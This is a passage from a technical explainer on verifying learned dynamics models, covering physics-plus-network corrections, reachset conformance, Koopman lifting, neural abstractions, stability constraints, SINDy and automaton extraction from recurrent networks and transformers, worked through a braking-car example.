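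1. Write down the two formulas for the next gap and speed, with *pa* in place of the deceleration *a*. The parameter *p* is then the share of the commanded braking that the car delivers.
2. Fit *p* to recorded stops. If a command of 5 m/s² slows the car by 5 m/s² on average, *p* is 1.
3. Subtract the predicted deceleration from the observed one. The difference is the *residual*. Train a small network *r* to predict it from the speed and the brake command.
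4. Find a bound on *r*, and another on the error that remains after the correction.

In this design the correction *r* changes only the deceleration, so the relation between speed and distance stays exact. The correction also takes less data to check. How well a car brakes shouldn't depend on how far away the obstacle is, so *r* has two inputs instead of three, and a grid of test points 0.01 apart needs 10,000 points instead of a million. The saving depends on that assumption, which anyone can dispute. For instance, a puddle just in front of the obstacle could make the car brake less well there.

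### Limiting the correction

The team can build a limit on the correction into the network. If the network's last step computes 0.5 × tanh(*z*), its output always lies between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s², whatever the weights are. With a command of 5 m/s² and *p* = 1, the modelled car slows by at least 4.5 m/s² and stops within 400/9 ≈ 44.4 m. A verifier can prove this without analysing the network by allowing the correction to take any value in that range at every moment.

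This limits the model's correction, but the real brakes can still perform worse than the model allows. On a wet road where the car slows by only 3 m/s², the true residual is −2. The network can't output less than −0.5, so the model predicts a stop within 44.4 m, while the real car needs 66.7 m and hits the obstacle. The team therefore needs separate evidence that the true residual stays within the limit. That evidence could come from dense measurements with a smoothness assumption, the error bars of a Gaussian process, or an engineer's knowledge of the road's friction.

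The limit is still useful because it keeps predictions close to the physics even far from the training data, where an unrestricted network might predict a deceleration of 9 m/s² or none at all. It can also reveal a bad physical model. If the correction is stuck at −0.5 in many recorded stops, the true residual is probably larger, and the equations are missing something important.

### When the correction absorbs the physics

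The model's predictions depend only on the sum of the two parts. The car slows by *a* whether *p* = 1 and *r* = 0 or *p* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.4*a*. A flexible network can compensate for almost any *p*, so training may settle on a value that doesn't reflect the condition of the brakes. An engineer who reads *p* = 0.6 would then think that good brakes were failing.

A wrong split between the equations and the correction can also cause wrong predictions outside the data. Suppose the recorded commands go up to 5 m/s², and training ends with *p* = 1.2 and *r* = −0.2*a*. In an emergency the controller commands 8 m/s², which the car delivers. The equations contribute 9.6 m/s². If the correction stays at −1, its value at the edge of the data, the model predicts 8.6 m/s² and a stop from 20 m/s in 23.3 m, but the car needs 25 m. A limit of ±0.5 on the correction would have reduced this error, because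 only values of *p* from 0.9 to 1.1 could then have fitted the stops at 5 m/s².

In *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020) propose splitting the dynamics between the physical model and the learned correction so that the correction is as small as possible. Their method, APHYNITY, looks for the physical model closest to the observed dynamics and leaves only the remainder to the network. They prove that exactly one such split exists if a single model in the physical family is closest to the real system. This holds, for example, when the family is closed and convex (convex means that a mixture of any two members is also a member). APHYNITY trains both parts together by minimising the size of the correction plus a weighted error along whole trajectories, raising the weight until the model fits the data.

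APHYNITY was tested on simulated data with known parameters. The table shows the average error in the fitted parameters. "Reaction-diffusion" refers to two substances that spread and react with each other.

| System | Equations supplied | Equations alone | With unrestricted correction | With smallest correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction-diffusion | Complete | 0.17% | 25.4% | 0.096% |
| Reaction-diffusion | Without the reaction | 67.6% | 8.4% | 2.3% |
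| Waves | Complete | 1.38% | 0.71% | 0.70% |
| Waves | Without damping | 10.4% | 0.51% | 0.31% |
| Pendulum | Complete | 0.45% | 4.65% | 0.39% |
| Pendulum | Without friction | 13.2% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

The first row shows absorbed physics most clearly. The equations were complete, so the network had nothing to add, yet with an unrestricted correction the parameters were wrong by a quarter. That model still forecast far better than purely learned networks did, so testing only its forecasts could easily have missed the problem. Leaving out the correction can also distort the parameters. When the equations lacked the reaction, fitting them alone gave an error of 67.6%, because the parameters had to compensate for the missing reaction. The unrestricted correction did little harm in the wave tests, so absorption is not inevitable.

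Making the learned correction as small as possible doesn't always recover the true physical parameters. Suppose a car's brakes slow it by 4.8 m/s² at every speed, and air and rolling resistance add 0.02 m/s² for each m/s of speed. If the equations contain only a constant deceleration, and the recorded speeds are spread evenly from 0 to 20 m/s, the mean-square correction is smallest when the constant is 5.0 m/s². The correction then rises from −0.2 m/s² at standstill to 0.2 m/s² at 20 m/s. The combined model fits the data perfectly, but its constant overstates the brakes' deceleration by 0.2 m/s². To find the true value, the team would have to add resistance to the equations or measure the brakes separately.

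### Learned corrections for drones

A drone close to the ground gets extra lift from the air its rotors push down, which makes it hard to land precisely. In *Neural Lander*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018) measured the physical part of their model separately from the learned part, by weighing the drone and measuring its rotors' thrust on a test bench. An expert pilot then flew the drone for about six minutes, and they trained a network on the force that the physical model didn't account for. In flight, the controller cancels the force the network predicts.

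The stability proof requires the network to have a small Lipschitz constant. The extra force depends on the motor commands, but the controller needs the predicted force to compute those commands. The controller therefore uses the previous command in the prediction. This method converges only if the network's output changes little enough when the command changes. *Spectral normalisation* keeps the network's Lipschitz constant below a chosen value by scaling down the weights in each layer.

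The theorem bounds the drone's eventual distance from its planned position. The bound is roughly the largest error in the predicted force divided by a number that reflects how strongly the controller reacts to deviations. If that number were 10 newtons per metre, a largest error of 0.5 newtons would allow a deviation of 5 cm, and one of 5 newtons would allow 50 cm. The theorem assumes that the largest force error is finite but does not give its value. Shi and colleagues support this assumption by noting that networks tend to generalise well to data similar to their training data, but this is evidence more about typical errors than about the largest one.

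In flight tests, the correction reduced the height error at landing from 13 cm to zero. Without the limit on the Lipschitz constant, the controller sometimes produced unexpected commands that led to a crash. Flights over the edge of a table required new data and a network that also took the drone's horizontal position as input, because the first network's only position input was height above the floor, so it could not represent a table.

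*Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022) addresses wind that changes during flight. It represents the force that the physical model doesn't explain as *φ*(*x*) × *a*, where the network *φ* is the same in every wind and *a* is a short list of coefficients that depends on the wind. Training used 12 minutes of flight, with two minutes in each of six steady winds of up to 6.1 m/s. During flight, the controller keeps the network fixed and continually adjusts the coefficients to fit the measured force. The table gives the average distance from a figure-of-eight course, in centimetres.

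| Controller | No wind | Steady 12.1 m/s | Varying from 6.1 to 10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional nonlinear controller | 10.8 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| INDI, which estimates the unexplained force without a network | 6.3 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly's adaptation without a trained network | 5.0 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly with a network trained on another drone | 3.4 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

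Neural-Fly was the most accurate even at twice the highest wind speed in its training data. But at that speed, the error of INDI, which has no neural network, was within 1.4 cm of Neural-Fly's. Accuracy in strong wind therefore seems to come more from measuring the force during flight than from the network's ability to extrapolate.

Under Neural-Fly's stability theorem, the eventual tracking error grows with the part of the force that no choice of coefficients can reproduce, with measurement noise, and with how fast the wind changes. The theorem does not give values for these three quantities, so a guarantee in centimetres requires a bound on each.

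A drone can tolerate some model error because its controller can compensate. The drone tested could produce 2.2 times the thrust needed to carry its weight. O'Connell and colleagues say that operating near the motors' limits needs further research, and a car in an emergency stop is at a similar limit. If the road allows a deceleration of only 3 m/s², no controller can reach 5 m/s² by adapting. A proof for the car therefore needs a bound on the residual itself.

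Models of the atmosphere have no controller to compensate for their errors. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) introduced NeuralGCM, which adds learned terms to a physical core. The core's laws of motion still hold in a warmer climate, but terms learned from past weather have to extrapolate. Long runs are also a harder test than forecasts. If a learned term made clouds reflect slightly too little sunlight, a ten-day forecast would hardly change, but the simulated planet could warm noticeably over decades. Good forecasts are therefore weak evidence that a hybrid model is stable over long runs or accurate in a different climate.

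### Widening a simple model until it covers the data

A team can also keep the simple equations and widen their uncertainty instead of learning a correction. A model is *reachset conformant* if every recorded measurement lies inside the reachable set that the model gives for the same starting state and actions. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has developed methods for building such models. For the car, the procedure could be:

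1. Let the deceleration be 5 + *w*, where *w* may vary from moment to moment between −*α* and *α*.
2. Compute the reachable set for each recorded stop. From 20 m/s, the speed after *t* seconds is within *αt* of 20 − 5*t*.
3. Find the smallest *α* for which the sets contain every recorded speed.
4. Run the verifier on the model with this *α*.

Suppose that in the worst recorded stop the car is travelling at 15.4 m/s after one second, 10.5 after two and 5.9 after three. These speeds require an *α* of at least 0.4, 0.25 and 0.3, so *α* is the largest of these, 0.4. The modelled car then decelerates at 4.6 m/s² or more and stops within 43.5 m.

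Models with several sources of uncertainty need a rule for deciding which one to enlarge. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) chooses the combination that gives the reachable sets the smallest total size, summed over time and all tests. For linear models, finding this combination is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. In *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026), Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff extend the approach to nonlinear models. They replace the equations with linear approximations around each expected trajectory, solve the linear program, and then add enough uncertainty to cover the approximation error.

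The original equations don't change, so no network can absorb their parameters, but any wrong parameter also stays wrong. In one simulation, the drone was 5% heavier than the model assumed, and the method covered the difference by allowing larger disturbances. Weighing the drone would have given a tighter model. Allowing larger disturbances also makes the model less precise than it could be when the error is predictable. If a car always brakes a little worse at high speed, a learned correction can account for that, while *α* has to be large enough for the worst speed even when the car is driving slowly.

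The two approaches can be combined, because the nominal model may be any known function that is smooth enough. It could include a trained network with smooth activations, and *α* would then cover the network's remaining error. However, very steep functions can make the computed approximation error grow without limit. This sometimes happened with a model of an industrial robot, in which friction changes abruptly near zero speed.

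Reachset conformance is enough for a claim such as "the car never reaches the obstacle", but it treats each moment separately. *Trace conformance* is stricter, because one sequence of disturbances must reproduce the whole recording. Claims about the order of events, such as that the brakes recover within a second of slipping, require trace conformance. In tests with a simulated pendulum, the reachset-conformant models covered 99% of new recordings moment by moment but reproduced none of them in full. The trace-conformant models reproduced 98%, with sets of nearly the same size.

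### Behaviour that nobody recorded

A model that contains every recorded stop may not contain the next one. Lützow and colleagues prove that a new recording fits the model with an average probability of at least 1 − *k*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of recordings and *k* is the number of uncertainties the program adjusts. For the car, the program adjusts only *α*, so 99 recorded stops give a bound of 99%, the same as conformal prediction. With five adjustable uncertainties, the same stops would give a bound of 95%.

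They also tested the method on measurements from a KUKA industrial robot. With 200 recordings and seven adjustable uncertainties, the trace-conformant models were guaranteed to reproduce about 97% of new recordings on average, and they reproduced about 98%. However, each recording lasted only half a second, and the new ones came from the same pool of 34 movements as those used to build the model. A robot doing a different job might behave differently.

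Like the conformal guarantee, this one fails when the operating conditions change, as Lützow and colleagues acknowledge. If the recordings include no stop on ice, *α* stays at 0.4 and the verifier certifies a car that can't stop on ice. A single recorded icy stop at 1 m/s² raises *α* to 4, and the proof then fails on every road. New recordings can only widen the model, so a team that wants a certificate has a reason to stop collecting data early or to dismiss an awkward recording as an outlier.

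A monitor with a good speed sensor could detect the ice almost at once. After a tenth of a second, the model with *α* = 0.4 allows at most 19.54 m/s, and a car on ice would still be moving at 19.9 m/s. But by then the car would need nearly 200 m to stop, and the obstacle would be 58 m away.

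## Learning models of a kind that verifiers handle well

In most of the work described so far, a team trained a model first and then looked for a way to verify it. A team can instead first choose a family of models that verifiers analyse quickly, such as linear models, and fit only members of that family to the data. But if no model in the family behaves like the real system, collecting more data won't make the fitted model accurate.

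### Linear models in lifted coordinates

In a linear model, each variable's next value is a weighted sum of the present values. Any number of steps can be combined into a single weighted sum, as the 40 steps of the cruising car were, so a verifier can avoid the looseness that builds up from step to step. Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues point out in *Reachability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems after Koopman Operator Linearization* (2021) that existing methods are efficient even for linear systems with thousands of variables.

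Few real systems are linear, but some become linear once one adds variables. The standard example has two variables:

- *x* changes at the rate *ax*
- *y* changes at the rate *b*(*y* − *x*²)

The square makes the second equation nonlinear. We can add a third variable, *z* = *x*², which changes at the rate 2*x* × *ax* = 2*az*. Then *y* changes at the rate *by* − *bz*. All three rates are now weighted sums of *x*, *y* and *z*, and the new equations describe exactly the same motion as the old ones.

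Engineers call this *lifting* and call functions of the state, such as *x*², *observables*. The idea goes back to Bernard Koopman, who in 1931 connected nonlinear systems with linear ones that have infinitely many variables.

Linear models allow very short proofs. With *a* = −1 and *b* = −3, the quantity *y* − 3*x*² after *t* seconds is e^(−3*t*) times its starting value. Suppose it lies between 6 and 8 in every starting state and between 1 and 2 in every unsafe state. The system can then be unsafe only between 0.37 and 0.69 seconds after the start. If the quantity were negative in every unsafe state, the system could never reach one. *Data-driven Reachability Verification with Probabilistic Guarantees under Koopman Spectral Uncertainty* (2025) builds on time bounds of this kind and allows for uncertainty in rates estimated from data.

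Lifting also helps with the braking car. At a deceleration of 5 m/s², *v*² falls at the rate 10*v* and *d* falls at the rate *v*. With *v*² as an extra variable, the certificate *d* − *v*²/10 is a weighted sum of *d* and *v*², so a verifier that handles only linear expressions can use it.

The nonlinearity moves into the set of starting states. If *x* starts between 0.9 and 1.1, *z* starts between 0.81 and 1.21, but a box around both ranges includes impossible states such as *x* = 0.9 with *z* = 1.21. Bak and colleagues first try the proof with such a box, then split the box, and use a slower solver for nonlinear formulas only where that fails. The table compares their computing times with those of Flow\*, an established tool that works on the nonlinear equations. Each range of times covers three versions of the problem, with the unsafe region at different distances.

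| System | State variables | Observables | Lifted model | Flow\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two coupled oscillators | 4 | 131 | 0.6–54 s | 251–1,665 s |
| Biological model | 7 | 104 | 0.6–179 s | 239–261 s |
| Steam governor | 3 | 71 | 19–183 s | 61–285 s |
| Roessler attractor | 3 | 70 | 3.5–9.5 s | 55–78 s |

The two columns give times for proofs of different claims. Flow\* proves a claim about the original equations, whereas the faster proofs are about linear models fitted to simulations of those equations. Bak and colleagues measured the difference between the models and the equations only on simulations from the corners and centres of the starting sets, where it reached 5.8%. They don't expect guaranteed error bounds for systems known only through data.

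### Why most liftings are approximate

The exact lifting of the car no longer works once air resistance is included. If air resistance slows the car by a further *cv*², the rate of change of *v*² contains *v*³, the rate of change of *v*³ contains *v*⁴, and so on without end. An engineer has to drop the terms beyond some power, which causes a *truncation error*. Ignoring the *v*³ term is safe here because air resistance helps the car to stop, but in other models a truncation error could just as easily make the system appear safer than it is.

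For some systems, no finite list of continuous observables is good enough, however long it is. One of them is the ball that rolls at the rate *x* − *x*³ in a landscape with valleys at −1 and 1 and a ridge at 0:

1. Suppose that a finite list of continuous observables evolves linearly.
2. As time passes, the observables settle at final values. In a linear model these are fixed weighted sums of the starting values, so they change continuously with the ball's starting position.
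3. The real ball ends at 1 from any start to the right of the ridge, at −1 from any start to the left, and stays at 0 on the ridge itself.
4. The final values can change continuously across the ridge only if the observables are the same at −1, 0 and 1. The model then can't tell the two valleys apart.

*Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets* (2023) studies this obstacle for systems that can settle in several separate places or cycles, which a linear system can't do. It also gives an example of a system that settles into a repeating cycle and has an exact finite lifting, although no linear system has such a cycle. Chaos is another obstacle. *An overview of Koopman-based control* (Strässer, Worthmann and colleagues, 2025) associates it with a part of the Koopman operator that eigenvalues (fixed rates of growth or decay) don't describe.

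A truncation error can be hard to see in ordinary test results. In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) checked a network that had learned its own observables for a standard quadratic system and predicted 50 steps ahead. Its mean squared error on validation data was only 0.002, but a verifier with access to the true equations found 29 counterexamples where the error exceeded the tolerance of 0.1. The verifier certified the network on 99.03% of the starting states, so a team could restrict the system to those states.

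### Error bounds for lifted models

Engineers usually fit a lifted model by least squares. They choose a list of observables, record many states and their successors, and compute the weights that best predict the successors' observables. *SafEDMD* (Strässer, Worthmann and colleagues, 2024) adds an error bound to this procedure and uses it to design a controller that brings the system to a target state.

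They separate two sources of error. The *learning error* comes from limited data and the time between measurements. They prove that, with a chosen probability, it is at most a constant times the system's distance from the target, measured in the observables, plus another constant times the size of the control input. Both constants shrink with more data and more frequent measurements. Because the bound goes to zero at the target, the controller can bring the system all the way there.

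The *projection error* is the truncation error caused by an incomplete list of observables, and more data don't reduce it. Strässer and colleagues assume that it has a bound of the same form, which is true if the list is complete, as in the standard example. A later tutorial, *Koopman-based control of nonlinear systems with closed-loop guarantees* (2024), describes the method as the first of its kind with rigorous end-to-end guarantees, but for most systems somebody still has to justify the assumed bound.

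One of their tests used an upside-down pendulum, with its angle, its angular velocity and the sine of its angle as observables. This list is incomplete because the sine's rate of change depends on the cosine, which is not included. They fitted the model to 6,000 noisy simulated samples and set both constants in the error bound to 0.0003. The resulting controller stabilised the pendulum throughout the certified region. A standard controller based on an ordinary lifted linear model, without an error bound, failed. The certificate depends on the figure of 0.0003 being correct. The computation also grows with the sixth power of the number of observables, so doubling that number multiplies the work by 64.

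*Data-Driven Reachability of Nonlinear Lipschitz Systems via Koopman Operator Embeddings* (2026) estimates the modelling error from data instead. The method encloses the errors at the data points in a set, adds a margin for the states between those points, and widens the reachable set by both. The margin again relies on the assumption that the system has a known Lipschitz constant.

### Piecewise-affine models

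A *piecewise-affine* model divides the states into regions and uses a linear formula plus a constant in each. Every ReLU network has this form. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, use small ReLU networks to simplify equations that are already known but hard to verify:

1. Train a network to match the rates of change in the equations at sampled states.
2. Run a solver that searches the whole region of interest for a state where the network's error exceeds a chosen *ε*.
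3. If the solver finds one, add it to the samples and train again.
4. If the solver proves that there is none, allow a disturbance of up to *ε* in the network's output at every moment. The resulting model contains every motion of the original equations.

For example, suppose air resistance slows the car by 0.001*v*². Between 0 and 20 m/s, the network 0.01relu(*v*) + 0.02relu(*v* − 10) − 0.0125 approximates this to within 0.0125 m/s². The verifier has to analyse only two straight lines, one below 10 m/s and one above, and the added disturbance is less than 1% of the car's tolerance of 1.67 m/s².

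A second program, SpaceEx, treats the network as an *automaton* with one mode for each region, and computes reachable sets from mode to mode. 26 neurons can have 67 million combinations of on and off, but only eight of those combinations occurred in the jet-engine model. The table gives the sizes and total computing times.

| System | State variables | Neurons | Regions | Neural abstraction | Flow\* |
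|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 2 | 26 | 8 | 215 s | 1.3 s |
| Steam governor | 3 | 12 | 29 | 219 s | 62 s |
| Exponential | 2 | 28 | 12 | 308 s | Failed after 1,034 s |
| Water tank | 1 | 12 | 6 | 49 s | No result |
| First non-Lipschitz system | 2 | 10 | 12 | 19 s | No result |
| Second non-Lipschitz system | 2 | 22 | 32 | 59 s | No result |

The method was slower on the two systems that Flow\* could handle, but it also worked on four that Flow\* could not. Three of those four contain roots, which are infinitely steep at zero. Neural abstractions can handle them because the solver bounds the error directly instead of using a Lipschitz constant.

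Training also places the regions well. For the jet engine, a regular mesh of eight regions had a guaranteed error of 1.33, while networks with about nine regions averaged 0.11. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023) adds a simpler version with a constant rate in each region and a more complex one with smooth curves.

Sudden jumps are the main thing such a network can't express, because its output is continuous. Suppose the car's deceleration drops from 5 to 1 m/s² at the edge of a patch of ice. Any continuous function is wrong by at least 2 m/s² right beside the edge, so the misfit shows up as an *ε* that stops falling even as neurons are added. With an *ε* of 2 everywhere, the proof would have to allow for the car braking at only 3 m/s² on dry asphalt, and it would fail there too. An engineer can fix this by giving the ice its own mode or by letting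 *ε* vary from region to region.

Mathiesen and colleagues made the certification much faster by replacing the equations with local linear approximations that have proven error bounds. They certified networks with three layers of 64 neurons for ten systems with up to seven state variables, each in less than 95 seconds. The older solver ran for more than an hour on eight of the ten systems. These times don't include computing reachable sets, which may now be the harder part, since tools for automata handle large numbers of modes poorly.

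The certified *ε* covers only the network's distance from the equations, so the team still needs a bound on the equations' own error.

### Lipschitz limits and monotone networks

Engineers can also build one useful property into a network and leave it otherwise unconstrained. Neural Lander, for example, limits its network's Lipschitz constant, which keeps the predictions from changing abruptly. This limit is also one of the numbers needed to bound how errors grow.

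Such a network can't represent an abrupt change in the real system. For example, on the wet road described earlier, the deceleration falls from 4 to 1 m/s² at 25 m/s. A network whose output can change by only 0.1 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed needs a range of 30 m/s to make that change. Close to 25 m/s, it will be wrong by at least 1.5 m/s², however much it is trained.

The output of a *monotone* network can only rise, or only fall, as a given input increases. Engineers can guarantee this by using only non-negative weights and activation functions that never decrease. If the predicted stopping distance can only rise with speed and fall with grip, then over a range of conditions it is largest at the highest speed and the lowest grip. A verifier can find that maximum by evaluating the network once, at that point, instead of searching the whole range.

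The assumption is dangerous if it is false in part of the range. Suppose an engineer believes that brakes always work better the warmer they are. The recorded decelerations are 4.5 m/s² for cold brakes, 6 for warm ones and 3 for overheated ones, with equally many stops of each kind. The non-decreasing function with the smallest squared error predicts 4.5 in all three cases. For overheated brakes, this gives a stopping distance of 44.4 m, but the car needs 66.7 m and hits the obstacle. The average error over all stops is zero, so the engineer has to look at the overheated stops separately to notice that the prediction is too high in every one of them.

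### Stability by construction

A system is *stable* at a target state if it returns there after a disturbance. Engineers prove this with a *Lyapunov function* *V*, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system moves. Such a function is hard to find for a finished network, so *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models* (2020) trains *V* and the dynamics model together and corrects the model's predicted motion wherever *V* doesn't fall fast enough. The correction subtracts just enough motion in the direction of *V*'s steepest increase to make *V* fall at the required rate. The finished model is stable from every starting state, so no verifier has to check it.

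The correction works in the same way when the real system is unstable. Suppose a system drifts away from zero at the rate 0.5*x*, and the uncorrected network has learned this perfectly. Let *V* = *x*², and require *V* to fall at least at the rate *V*:

1. Under the network's prediction, *V* rises at the rate 2*x* × 0.5*x* = *x*².
2. To make it fall at the rate *x*² instead, the correction has to subtract *x* from the predicted motion.
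3. The corrected model moves at the rate −0.5*x*, towards zero.

Starting from *x* = 1, the real system is at 7.4 after four seconds, but the model predicts 0.14. A test might not reveal this error if all the data came from close to the target, because at *x* = 0.01 the true and predicted rates differ by only 0.01.

The method is therefore suitable only for systems already known to be stable, and *Learning Stabilizable Deep Dynamics Models* (2022) states this premise when it summarises the method. A real system may also be stable in more than one place. Forcing a model of the ball to be stable at 1 makes it predict that a ball resting at −1 rolls uphill and over the ridge. *Learning Dynamics Models with Stable Invariant Sets* (2020) relaxes the constraint so that the model can settle into a set of states, such as a cycle, instead of a single point. *Almost Surely Stable Deep Dynamics* (2021)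 extends the approach to models that move in discrete steps and to random ones.

*Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability* (2023) trains the dynamics model, the controller and the Lyapunov function together, so that the model is always stable under the learned controller. Whether the controller stabilises the real system depends on how accurate the model is, and the stability constraint provides no evidence of that accuracy.

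### Training the dynamics together with certificates

Built-in stability is much less risky when the learned system is a plan for a robot's movements, because the robot's motors make it follow the plan, so the designers can choose a stable one. *Scalable and Efficient Continual Learning from Demonstration* (2023) uses built-in stability this way for robots that learn movements from examples.

Binny, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning*, add a safety certificate. They train three networks together. One gives the velocity of the robot's hand at each position, and another is a Lyapunov function for reaching the target. The third is a *barrier function*, which must be positive inside obstacles and zero or negative at the starting positions, and must not rise along the motion wherever it is close to zero. If these conditions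 hold, the hand can't enter an obstacle. Training penalises violations at sampled positions, and a program keeps searching for new violations and adding their positions to the sample.

A final check uses conformal prediction on random positions to establish, with at least 99% confidence, that at least 99% of positions satisfy all the conditions. If the program finds no violations, 459 samples are enough. But a barrier proof needs the conditions to hold at every relevant position. The two-dimensional workspace is a square 2 units wide, so the remaining 1% could be a square 0.2 units wide, and a path might pass through it into an obstacle. The program could reduce the permitted share of violating positions to one in a million with about 4.6 million samples, which is feasible because each sample only requires evaluating the networks.

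Binny and colleagues compared their neural method with an earlier one that uses polynomials for both the motion and the certificates. The polynomial method gives an absolute guarantee that the robot reaches the target from anywhere, but it produced no satisfactory result for two of eight handwriting shapes because the demonstrations passed through obstacles. On the other six shapes, the neural method had a smaller mean squared error for four and a larger one for two.

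It would be a mistake to train a model of tyres or traffic this way. When the certificate doesn't fit the learned dynamics, training can change the dynamics until it does. This is desirable for a robot's plan, which the designers control, but it would make a world model predict safety where the data show danger.

### Equations fitted from a library of terms

*Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics* (SINDy), which Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz introduced in 2016, looks for a short equation. For the car's deceleration, it would work as follows:

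1. List candidate terms, for example 1, *v*, *v*² and *v*³.
2. Estimate the deceleration at each moment from the recorded speeds.
3. Find the weighted sum of the terms that fits best.
4. Remove the terms with small weights, fit the remaining ones again, and repeat until nothing changes.

If the result is 4.8 + 0.02*v*, an engineer can recognise the second term as air and rolling resistance. A verifier can prove that the car stops within 41.7 m using only the fact that the deceleration is never below 4.8 m/s². But short equations aren't always easy to verify. The "exponential" system that Flow\* could not handle has just two equations, but one contains the sine of an exponential of a cube.

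Noise is a serious problem because the method needs rates of change. If speed readings are accurate to within 0.05 m/s and taken 0.1 seconds apart, the deceleration calculated from two of them can be wrong by 1 m/s². Taking readings a second apart reduces this error to 0.1 m/s², but averages out any changes within that second.

A poorly chosen threshold can also remove terms that matter. If the program removes every weight below 0.05, it discards the term 0.02*v*, which contributes 0.4 m/s² at 20 m/s. If the speeds are evenly spread, refitting then gives the same misleading constant, 5.0 m/s², as in the grey-box example. Measuring speed as a fraction of 20 m/s would raise the weight to 0.4 and keep the term.

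A term missing from the library is harder to detect. The force on a pendulum depends on the sine of its angle. If the library contains only powers up to the cube, and the recorded angles stay within 1 radian of hanging straight down, the best fit is about 0.998*θ* − 0.158*θ*³. This matches the sine to within about 0.001 on that range, so the model will do very well in tests on similar data. At 3 radians, when the pendulum is almost upside down, the sine is 0.14 but the formula gives −1.26, so the model predicts that gravity pushes the pendulum upwards. A physicist can spot the error from the formula alone, because the force has to repeat after every full turn.

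## Extracting finite-state and symbolic models from trained networks

A team can also work in the opposite order: train whatever network predicts best, derive a simpler model from it, and run the verifier on that. The simpler model may be a finite-state machine, a formula or a short program. (A ReLU network needs little extraction, since it already amounts to an automaton with one mode per region.)

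What the team has to prove depends on whether the network stays in use. If the team extracts a braking formula from the network fitted to ten thousand stops and then discards the network, the formula no longer has to match it closely. The team can compare the formula with the real car and bound its error, as with any hand-written equation. But if a network keeps driving the car, a proof about the extracted model applies only if that model covers everything the network can do. Many extraction methods check this only on samples.

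### Learning an automaton by queries

A *finite automaton* has a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each input symbol. A *recurrent network* also reads a sequence one symbol at a time, but its state is a list of numbers with practically endless possible values. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. The algorithm uses two kinds of query. A *membership query* runs the network on a sequence to find out how the network classifies it. An *equivalence query* compares a proposed automaton with the network and returns a *counterexample*, a sequence that the two classify differently, if there is one.

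For example, suppose a network reads the car's sensor reports, *c* for clear and *o* for obstacle. It should output "brake" once it has read two obstacle reports in a row, and keep doing so from then on. L\* would proceed as follows:

1. Membership queries for the empty sequence, *c* and *o* all give "don't brake". The first proposal is therefore an automaton with one state that never brakes.
2. An equivalence query returns the counterexample *oo*, for which the network brakes.
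3. L\* now also tests what happens when another *o* follows each sequence. The network brakes after *oo* but not after *co*, so "the last report was *o*" has to be a separate state.
4. More membership queries show that the network keeps braking whatever follows *oo*, and that *oc* leads back to the start. The new proposal has three states: no obstacle in the last report, one obstacle, and braking.
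5. An equivalence query finds no counterexample, and L\* returns this automaton.

This takes only 11 different membership queries. The equivalence queries are harder, because there are infinitely many sequences to compare. Weiss and her co-authors approximate them by building a second automaton. They divide the network's internal states into regions and work out the transitions by following a single sample from each region. When the two automata give different results for a sequence, Weiss and her co-authors run the network on it. If the network's output differs from the proposed automaton's, the sequence is a counterexample. Otherwise, the regions are too coarse and one of them has to be split.

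Every counterexample found this way is genuine. But Weiss and colleagues point out that the network can still differ from both automata when the automata agree with each other, and they leave a guarantee to future work.

For a small network, a verifier might be able to supply that guarantee. It would have to show that every internal state in a region, not just a sample of them, moves to the region the automaton specifies. The braking example needs six such proofs, one for each combination of three regions and two symbols, and three more to show that each region always gives the right output. If all nine proofs succeed and the network starts in the right region, the automaton matches it on sequences of any length.

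### Networks with perfect test scores

The method works well on networks that have learned a simple rule. Weiss and her co-authors trained 54 networks on randomly generated languages and recovered the intended automaton exactly from 36 of them.

Extraction also found mistakes that ordinary tests had missed. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no errors on 40,000 training examples or 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the extraction program found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. Another network, which checked whether brackets were balanced, classified all of its roughly 44,600 training examples correctly, but the program found an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted.

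Extraction from the email network never finished. After about three minutes, the program had proposed an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training examples was hardly better than guessing. The attempt was useful for finding failures, but it produced nothing a verifier could use.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, don't pass an internal state from one symbol to the next. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) therefore trains a substitute model that does, and extracts the automaton from the substitute. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) object that the resulting automaton describes the substitute rather than the transformer. They instead use the transformer's own activations just before its output. When one of their small transformers had learned the intended language,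 the method recovered the correct automaton.

In one of their tests, they trained three transformers to tell whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones, then extracted an automaton from each. The networks were accurate only on sequences shorter than the 32 symbols used in training, and did no better than guessing near the end of 100-symbol sequences. Yet two of the three automata were exactly correct. A verifier could prove that these two automata handle sequences of any length, but the proof would not hold for the networks.

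Adriaensen and Maene also trained transformers only on acceptable sequences. These transformers did not learn the state that a sequence enters once it becomes unacceptable, and most of the automata extracted for three simple languages lacked it too. If none of the car's recorded stops ended in a crash, an automaton extracted from the trained network could easily lack a crash state too, and a verifier would then trivially prove that the car never crashes.

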